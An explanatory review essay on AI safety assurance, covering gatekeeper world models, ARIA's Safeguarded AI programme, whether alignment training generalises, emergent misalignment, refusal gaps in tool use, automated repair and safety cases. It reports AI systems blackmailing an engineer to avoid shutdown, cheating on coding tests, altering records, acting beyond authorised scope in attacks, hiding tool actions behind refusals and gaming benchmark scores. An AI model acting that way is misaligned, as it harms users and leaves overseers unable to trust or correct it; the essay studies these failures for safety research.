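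How much repeated actions add to the risk depends on the kind of doubt. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1 per cent, that is about 90 per cent for 100 steps. If the doubt is instead about whether the model matches the refrigerator's insulation, it stays at 1 per cent for the whole series, because the model is either right every time or wrong every time.

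Engineers can reduce the doubt about the world model by comparing its predictions with real measurements. If the temperature stays within the predicted range on 300 separate occasions, the 3/n rule gives them 95 per cent confidence that the model misses on at most about 1 per cent of similar occasions. To match a proved bound of one in a million, they would need about 3 million occasions without a miss. They therefore face the problem of testing for rare failures again, but these tests concern the refrigerator, so the results still hold when the owner installs a new AI system.

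The actions used to test the world model have to resemble those that the new system proposes. If the model underestimates warming on hot afternoons, an AI system that searches widely for ways to save electricity may find that switching off the cooling at those times is profitable and passes the check. Its actions would then fall where the model is wrong far more often than random ones would. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem for specifications, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The problem applies to world models as well.

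Some critics think the world is too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be inside the AI system, in a form nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity.

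### A cautious predictor of harm

A gatekeeper could use several world models instead of relying on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, but nobody knows which. If every theory fits the data equally well, the safe course is to listen to the member who predicts the most harm. If some fit better, the gatekeeper can ignore those that have become implausible.

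The plausibility of a theory τ after seeing data D is its posterior probability, which is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability that it gave to the data:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

The gatekeeper ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. The main theorem concerns the true theory τ*. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action,

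P(harm | τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | τ) among the theories kept.

The pharmacy might have four theories about its refrigerator, each with a prior of 25 per cent (these figures are invented):

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that switching off spoils the vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 60% | 0.1% |
| The door seal is worn | 30% | 2% |
| The thermometer is in a cold spot | 8% | 30% |
| The compressor is failing and may not restart | 2% | 90% |

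Averaging the theories gives a risk of about 4.9 per cent. For a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent probability, δ is 0.05, so α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. With α at 0.01, the gatekeeper keeps all four theories and the limit is 90 per cent. Setting α at 0.1 would leave only the first two theories and lower the limit to 2 per cent, but the theorem would then hold with a probability of less than 60 per cent. Gathering more evidence is a better way to lower the limit. After one successful restart under supervision, the probability of the failing-compressor theory would drop to about 0.2 per cent, so the gatekeeper would discard it and the limit would fall to 30 per cent.

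A second theorem uses a simpler rule, which selects the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. If the data are independent and come from an unchanging source, the selected theory never underestimates the true risk after enough data. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough.

Both theorems assume that the true theory has a prior above zero, so the doubt from the previous calculation remains as doubt about whether the true theory is on the list. A longer list makes the assumption more likely to hold but weakens the result. If a million theories start out equally likely, α must be below one in 20 million for the same 95 per cent guarantee, and almost any theory can then block an action.

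Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a game played on a machine with ten levers. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 that were equally likely at the start, determined the levers' average payoffs. If a payoff went above a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most rewarding levers were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted at most 25 turns, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting.

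With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With moderate values, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But for 1,024 equally likely rules, the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001, so the useful settings were presumably outside the guarantee. Even a guardrail that knew the true rule often let the agent die when it allowed any action with up to a 10 per cent risk of death. As Bengio and colleagues point out, 25 actions that each carry a 10 per cent risk have a combined 93 per cent chance of killing the agent.

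This method doesn't require a written definition of harm, but someone has to supply data about harm, and those data can be wrong. The theories "the vaccines spoiled" and "the log shows that the vaccines spoiled" make the same predictions until someone, or the AI system itself, tampers with the log, so earlier data can't distinguish them. A small α would keep both theories under consideration, and if tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the gatekeeper could block the first attempt to tamper.

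The theorems also assume exact posteriors, which usually take too much computation to calculate. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate them, and they list preventing the agent from finding loopholes in that network's estimates as an open problem.

Bengio's larger proposal is Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests using it to help human scientists, to check the actions that AI agents propose, and to make research on more capable AI safer. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objected to AI tools as a safety plan because a user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best next action in a loop. This is a serious worry if anyone can question Scientist AI freely, but it matters less if the system is used inside a gatekeeper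 and returns only a probability.

### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) distinguishes symbols, such as program code, from physical machines. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The guarantee covered bugs in the code but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even perfect code would leave about four fifths of the risk. Dickson expects that guarantees will, at best, cover rough approximations of the world over short periods.

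Ammann accepts much of this. She thinks a rough model is good enough if it errs in the safe direction, and a short-term guarantee is useful if the system has to renew it before continuing. They disagree mainly about how often a model cautious enough to be safe would still permit anything worth doing.

DNA synthesis is the main test case. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a system that accepts a DNA sequence for synthesis only if the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating a whole body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds thinks a related proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

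Ammann answers that showing a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting the illness. It would be enough to model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, and to find that no interaction lets the virus in. She admits that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies, and that her broader plan for biological defence is too hard for current technology. This is a good reply to the argument about simulating whole bodies, but it covers only infection, and Dickson also mentions sequences that someone inserts directly into human cells.

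Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the original paper, defends a simpler version in a comment on Ammann's essay. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse all others. This avoids having to model the biology by giving up the world model. The gatekeeper would enforce a limit on actions, like the assistant's list of approved tools, and the board would have to judge what each sequence does.

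Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only shifts the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. The calculation with 1 per cent doubt supports him. Ammann replies that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets outsiders examine them. An outsider could measure how fast the pharmacy's refrigerator warms up, which is easier than finding an unstated assumption in a large language model. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that model weights are far too large for formal verification, but this objection doesn't apply to a gatekeeper, which checks proposed actions rather than weights.

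Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that a DNA synthesiser has the wiring the proof assumes, and that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't confirm which system is answering. Ammann, who directs an ARIA research programme, treats this as unfinished work in the programme's 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*.

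There is also disagreement about how much AI will help. Dickson grants that AI will probably get better at proving theorems, but expects major help with modelling and specification to come only with superintelligence, which would be too late. Since then, AI has improved faster at mathematics and programming than many people expected. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Because the test involved software, it doesn't show that AI can write a trustworthy model of a hospital. Ammann herself expects that as proofs become easier to produce, more will depend on specifications and assumptions that people have to audit.

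In the comments on Ammann's essay, a reader who attended the workshop where the original paper was drafted makes a more general complaint. The reader says that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but when they discuss importance, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. The complaint seems fair for a system with no fixed task, since Ammann's best examples are jobs that engineers can describe in advance.

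### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, which ARIA backs with £59 million. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the position paper. According to Ammann, its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

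ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper workflow needed. It cancelled this plan in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the necessary abilities would soon be available without a dedicated team. ARIA redirected the money to the programme's open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

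ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, although the first-round projects could finish. ARIA says progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI might not become openly available. Open availability considerably weakens the case for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose owners use one.

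Ammann took over as director, and in her thesis of May 2026 she describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall needs a fairly small world model, which mostly has to describe the software and what an attacker can do. The change therefore moves the programme closer to problems like seL4 and further from problems like the pharmacy.

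ARIA's call for cybersecurity teams closed on 1 July 2026, but the more recent version of its *Safeguarded AI* page invites further proposals on a rolling basis. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, using AI to help build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate group will attack each system they produce.

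## Does behaviour learned in training carry over to new tasks?

A gatekeeper needs a new world model for each job, and for some jobs, such as writing letters, nobody knows how to build a useful one. Training might make this work unnecessary. Developers already train models to be honest and to stay within their instructions. If a model learns honesty as a general disposition, it should also be honest in tasks its developers never thought of.

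A disposition to behave safely that carried over from training to new tasks would deal with unforeseen tasks directly. It resembles what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted when they argued that engineers must verify what a system is trying to do. But nobody has proved that training produces such a disposition. Researchers train a model on some tasks, test it on others and measure how often the behaviour carries over. A good result shows that the behaviour usually carried over to the tasks tested, but it may not carry over to the next one.

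### From health advice to computer code

OpenAI has published some of the best evidence that good behaviour carries over. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model turned these traits into realistic conversations in twelve fields, including law, education and engineering, with criteria for a good answer to each. The researchers then trained two models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They trained one on a standard mix of data and the other on the same mix with 5 per cent replaced by the new conversations, using the same amount of computation for both.

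The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. The model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

In a harder test, all the new conversations were about health. The resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health. One of these evaluations gives the model impossible programming tasks, which it can pass only by cheating. Its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, where 1 is best. Learning medical facts seems unlikely to explain this improvement. But a score of 0.40 presumably means the model still cheated more often than not.

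Jagadeesh and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits, they found no significant improvement, so the reward mattered more than what the conversations were about. The second model also refused more often, in 2.7 per cent of everyday chats instead of 1.5 per cent, and a model that refuses more can look safer. But it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when they compared only questions that both models answered.

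Test recognition is harder to rule out. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use, so this kind of training might only teach a model to behave well when a prompt looks like a test. To check, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at the 16 evaluations they had built from real user traffic. The second model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. One would expect that difference if test recognition explained part of the improvement, although the evaluations based on real traffic may also have left less room to improve.

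### Training on the test

Good test results can be misleading, as Anthropic found with a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that earlier Claude models sometimes chose blackmail, and that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. The technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), mostly attributes this to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and so taught the models little about how to behave when they could act through tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often in a related scenario when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character.

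The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test scenarios and in which the AI system behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI system also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1 per cent. However, this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it makes the test less able to detect a problem that is still there.

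Another training set looked much less like the test. It consisted of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without tools or any incentive to misbehave itself. Training on this set lowered the rate as much as training on the scenarios that closely resembled the test, with a twenty-eighth of the data. It also gave the best overall result in the wider audit.

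Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios resembling the test, still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. The blackmail test alone would not have revealed this difference. A later post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes failures in other simulated settings, where agents altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

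It is still hard to predict which training will carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on as many about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the first two mostly scored about the same, and in tasks with tools the three did not differ significantly. The tasks with tools included part of a test suite from Apollo Research and OpenAI's 2025 study of training against scheming, which measures covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly.

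Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents. When they used descriptions of the principles Claude should follow and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. They also report that improvements from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. The two experiments used different documents, models and later training, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. A developer therefore can't tell from a set of fine-tuning examples alone how they will generalise.

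### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour learned on one task can also spread to unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. In reply to prompts that had nothing to do with programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that the rate of such answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20 per cent.

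According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when they used insecure code but presented it as educational. The security flaws alone therefore don't explain the change, and the model seems to have also learned something about why they were written. One theory is that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that training on insecure code without an explanation strengthens a malicious one. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to such characters, and when they strengthened these patterns, the model misbehaved across many tasks. Other researchers attribute the effect to the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each theory rests on different data and models, so nobody has been able to test them against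 each other.

If the theory about characters is right, it would also explain why rewards for good health advice reduced cheating in code. Jagadeesh and colleagues set out to test this idea. But the theory would also imply a risk for a firm that fine-tunes its office assistant on a few thousand old documents, because a flaw in them might affect the assistant's work on unrelated tasks.

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is less common than the first results implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the new task before they began to misbehave elsewhere. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. The concentration in large models is still a concern, because the most capable systems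 are probably large too.

It is also difficult to tell whether a repair has worked. In one set of experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage almost at once. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) explains that this was largely an artefact of the good and bad examples having different lengths. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three repair methods that reduced misbehaviour but made some of what remained appear only in response to triggers, which were sometimes harmless prompts. A test without those triggers would make the repair look more complete than it was.

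Domingues and colleagues built a more careful test of the effect, with about 400 questions for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions about the fine-tuning topic, and for most datasets they compared each model with one trained on the same prompts but with good answers. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could differ a lot in which behaviours had changed. A buyer who saw only the overall rate wouldn't know whether to worry about a model's medical advice or its treatment of job applicants.

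### Refusals in chat and through tools

If the owner of the office assistant sees it refuse a harmful request in chat, she might assume it would also refuse to carry out the request with its tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote matched prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and posed each request once as plain chat and once with tools available, such as one that changes a student's grade. They used twenty fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it lacked an approval or exposed private data.

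| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with tools | Same, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-14B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe tool call. Command R looks safest, but mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on 11 per cent of all harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The prompts with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the difference from chat may come partly from the wording.

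A model can also refuse a request in its reply while acting on it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a harmful request, a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. In a third of the cases where a model used the tool, it also wrote a refusal. Fetching a page does little harm, but if the tool had sent money, a person reading only the reply would have thought no payment had been made. The researchers then trained models to refuse the same requests in plain text. This reduced the tool calls in some models without stopping them from using the tool for harmless requests, but it did not eliminate unsafe calls.

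These models are small or fairly old, and a leading model might do better. Still, Kutasov and colleagues found a similar gap in Claude 4, and *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training from human feedback corrected a misaligned model in chat but not in tasks with tools. The gap may be easier to narrow than these results suggest. When Anthropic added descriptions of tools to its chat-based safety training, misbehaviour in the blackmail-type scenarios fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the training requests.

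Refusals don't always carry over to uncommon languages either.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what it had done. It sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking first, and it was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI therefore could not count on a new version to keep the good behaviour of the old one. A few months earlier, Jagadeesh and colleagues had found that corrigibility and openness about their own reasoning were among the weaker traits of recent models.

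Jain described a trade-off that may explain part of this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the new model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. An agent that tries harder to get past obstacles may also try to get past a missing permission. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, and the press reports don't give failure rates, so it's hard to judge how serious the problem was.

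The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI did release, in simulated security work, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack by slipping malicious code into software that others rely on, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests, it attacked simulated targets even though its instructions put anything not on a list out of bounds. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope and went ahead anyway, so better understanding of the rule would not have prevented those cases.

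The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. If the model thought nothing real was at stake, the figures here could be too high. In the evaluations by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the worry was that recognising a test would make a model look too good.

### Automated repair

If training leaves gaps, developers can look for them and train again, and AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to repair ten known failures, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and saw the scores.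 They repeated this for up to two days.

The study measures progress on each benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1. For each failure, the agents had to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on another, the ordinary average is one-third, but the geometric mean is zero. So the agents could not make up for a neglected benchmark by doing very well on the others.

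Chen and colleagues also tested the repairs on material the agents had not worked on. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all open-ended conversations with an automated auditor, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the result did not generalise, which agrees with Anthropic's experience of training on lookalike scenarios.

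However, the hidden benchmarks cover the same ten failures. They show that a repair for flattery works on another test of flattery, but not that it works on every task. The repairs were also incomplete. In runs that compared versions of the system on flattery, the full version closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

Another experiment was closer to ordinary practice. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent in an automated audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. This is impressive for so little data, but here Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the audit score, so the result is weaker evidence about behaviour outside the audit.

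The researchers also found cheating in 2.4 per cent of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of the same model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) focuses more on the risk of honest mistakes, arguing that automated research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, especially where the work is hard to check. Fixed benchmarks reduce this risk for the failures they measure.

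### A lower average and the worst task

Most of the successes above are lower average failure rates, and an average can improve while one task gets worse. Suppose an assistant does 1,000 tasks equally often and fails on 2 per cent of requests in each. After new training, it fails on 0.1 per cent of requests in 999 of the tasks and on 10 per cent in the last. Its overall failure rate falls from 2 per cent to about 0.11 per cent. If the last task is reading drug doses, a hospital that uses the assistant for that task would be better off with the old model.

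The results from Jagadeesh and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how common such tasks might be. Results got significantly worse on three of their 53 evaluations. If the 53 were a random sample of everything people might use the model for, we could be 95 per cent confident, by the Clopper–Pearson method, that at most about 14 per cent of uses got significantly worse. But researchers choose evaluations to cover problems they already know about, so the sample isn't random and even this weak limit doesn't strictly hold. The limit also applies only to how many uses got worse, not to how much worse any of them got.

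To establish a limit on how badly a system could behave in any task, testers would have to measure every task separately or, as Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies, assume something about how behaviour in tested tasks relates to behaviour in the rest. A proven theory of why training generalises might justify such an assumption, but researchers still disagree about why training models on insecure code changed their behaviour in unrelated tasks.

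Automated repair has the same difficulty with failures that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong, because an agent has no score to improve until someone finds the failure and builds a test for it.

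## Should a general-purpose model be assured once, or separately for each use?

Automated repair helps only with failures that someone has noticed, and different people notice different failures. A hospital can check how a model handles its consultants' letters, which the model's developer has never seen. But the hospital's staff can't test whether the model could break into a power company's network, and they would have little reason to try. Some safety engineers conclude that each use of a model needs its own assessment, whereas AI developers mostly assess the model itself.

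### Why each use might need its own assessment

Khlaaf thinks that anyone who deploys a general model in several fields should define the conditions in which it will run (its operational design domain) and assess the risks for each intended use. Most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying those conditions. She considers this approach intractable for a general model because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore sees no point in insisting that assessors first work out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task.

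The usual entries for a car, such as weather, don't help with a chatbot, so Khlaaf proposes five headings for AI systems in general. The right-hand column below shows how a hospital might start filling them in (the hospital example is not hers).

| Heading | What it covers | A hospital that summarises letters for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the job | Turning consultants' letters into plain English |
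| People | Users, people described in the data, and anyone who checks the output | Patients, consultants, a nurse who reads each summary |
| Vectors | The parts through which a fault or attack can enter | Scanned letters, the model, the patient website |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language and so on | Patients who read little English |
| Assets | Data, equipment, money and staff | Medical records |

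The hospital has to consider every heading, even where it expects no risk. Under "people", it also has to decide the nurse's role. Khlaaf, whose list of possible roles includes "warm body", complains that developers often point to a "human in the loop" without specifying what role that person has.

A supplier that uses the same model for invoices would fill in the table differently. A wrong date might cost the supplier a late fee but make a patient miss an operation, so a single risk rating for "gets dates wrong" would be of little use in either setting. Khlaaf leaves methods for estimating the likelihood of such errors to future research. Her sample entry for biased text puts the likelihood between one in a thousand and one in ten, a range too wide to settle most decisions.

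Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology goes further in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He follows Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, in treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, their instructions and its surroundings. Testing a model on its own can show only how reliable it is, and reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still be used to marginalise a group of people. A weather model can get a forecast wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

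Dobbe also worries about the distance between the people who build a model and the people who understand the work it will do. This has long been a problem with outsourced software, and a company that builds its product on someone else's model outsources the part that is hardest to inspect.

Dobbe's argument shows that nobody should call a model safe without saying how people will use it, but it doesn't make work on the model pointless. Although the seL4 kernel isn't safe on its own either, its proof is useful to anyone who needs to keep programs apart. Dobbe himself wants engineers to translate the whole system's safety requirements into requirements on its parts, and someone then has to check the parts.

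### Hazards that belong to no single use

Suppose a shop uses a general-purpose model to answer customers' questions about deliveries. The shop's risk assessment would probably cover wrong delivery dates and leaked addresses. But a visitor could ask the model to find a flaw in a bank's software, and the shop's staff wouldn't know how to test for that. If a thousand companies use the same model, an attacker can pick the one with the weakest controls, so good assessments at the other 999 would do little to protect the bank.

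Agents cause a different problem because an operational design domain describes the assignment, but the agent chooses the steps. An agent asked to compare suppliers' prices might write a program, open an account on a website or pass part of the job to another agent, and nobody assessed those subtasks as intended uses. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a group of agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The intended use was a test, but the agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

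That incident also happened before the agents had any customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) therefore treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger during development as well as after release. Assessments that begin with a customer's intended use would come too late to address the danger during development.

Assessing what all uses share can also make rare faults easier to detect. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one request in a million, spread evenly over all its uses. If 1,000 customers each test 3,000 requests, each customer has a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Together they have a 95 per cent chance, but only if someone collects the results.

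### How a safety case can cover a whole model

A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe enough in general can write a safety case for it. Lee and colleagues describe the usual structure, which has three kinds of element. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A simplified case about hacking might look like this:

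- **Claim:** the model cannot attack a well-defended network without human help.
- **Argument:** such an attack requires finding unknown flaws and turning them into working attacks, and a model that fails at this on practice targets would also fail on real ones.
- **Evidence:** experts gave the model tools and practice targets, and it failed on all of them.

Writing the argument down separately lets a critic challenge it even if the test results are correct. For example, the practice targets may be harder than some real ones, or the experts may not have got the model to perform at its best.

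Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four main types of argument in a 2024 paper, *Safety Cases*, on which much later work builds.

| Argument | Why the model won't cause a catastrophe | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't, even if it tries | New abilities, better tools, or deliberate failure in tests |
| Control | Other measures would stop it | A way around those measures |
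| Trustworthiness | It could, but it wouldn't | Good behaviour that doesn't carry over from tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges it safe | An adviser that is wrong or dishonest |

The PocketFlow proof could support a control argument, and the results on training could support a trustworthiness argument. Lee and colleagues classify arguments by their reasoning instead. A comparative argument, for example, would be that a system is no more dangerous than the one it replaces.

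An inability argument can cover every task without a list of tasks. Let H(t) mean that the model causes a certain harm while doing task t, and let A mean that it has a certain ability. If

H(t) requires A, for every task t, and the model lacks A,

then H(t) is false for every t. A model that can't find an unknown software flaw can't find one while it answers questions about deliveries or writes a poem. But this works only for harms that take unusual skill. Nobody can argue that a model is unable to write "50 mg" instead of "5 mg".

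### OpenAI's Critical designation

Inability arguments expire when models become more capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own set of safety rules, defines capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
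- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this threshold. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical, seven months after releasing the first model it treated as High.

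OpenAI based the decision on several tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack that broke out of a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page file.

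A single success like this refutes a claim that a model can't do something, while even many failures leave some doubt. Astra's success is little evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, and the argument that Sol lacks the ability might still hold. But someone could weaken that argument by giving the older model better tools or more time than OpenAI's testers did.

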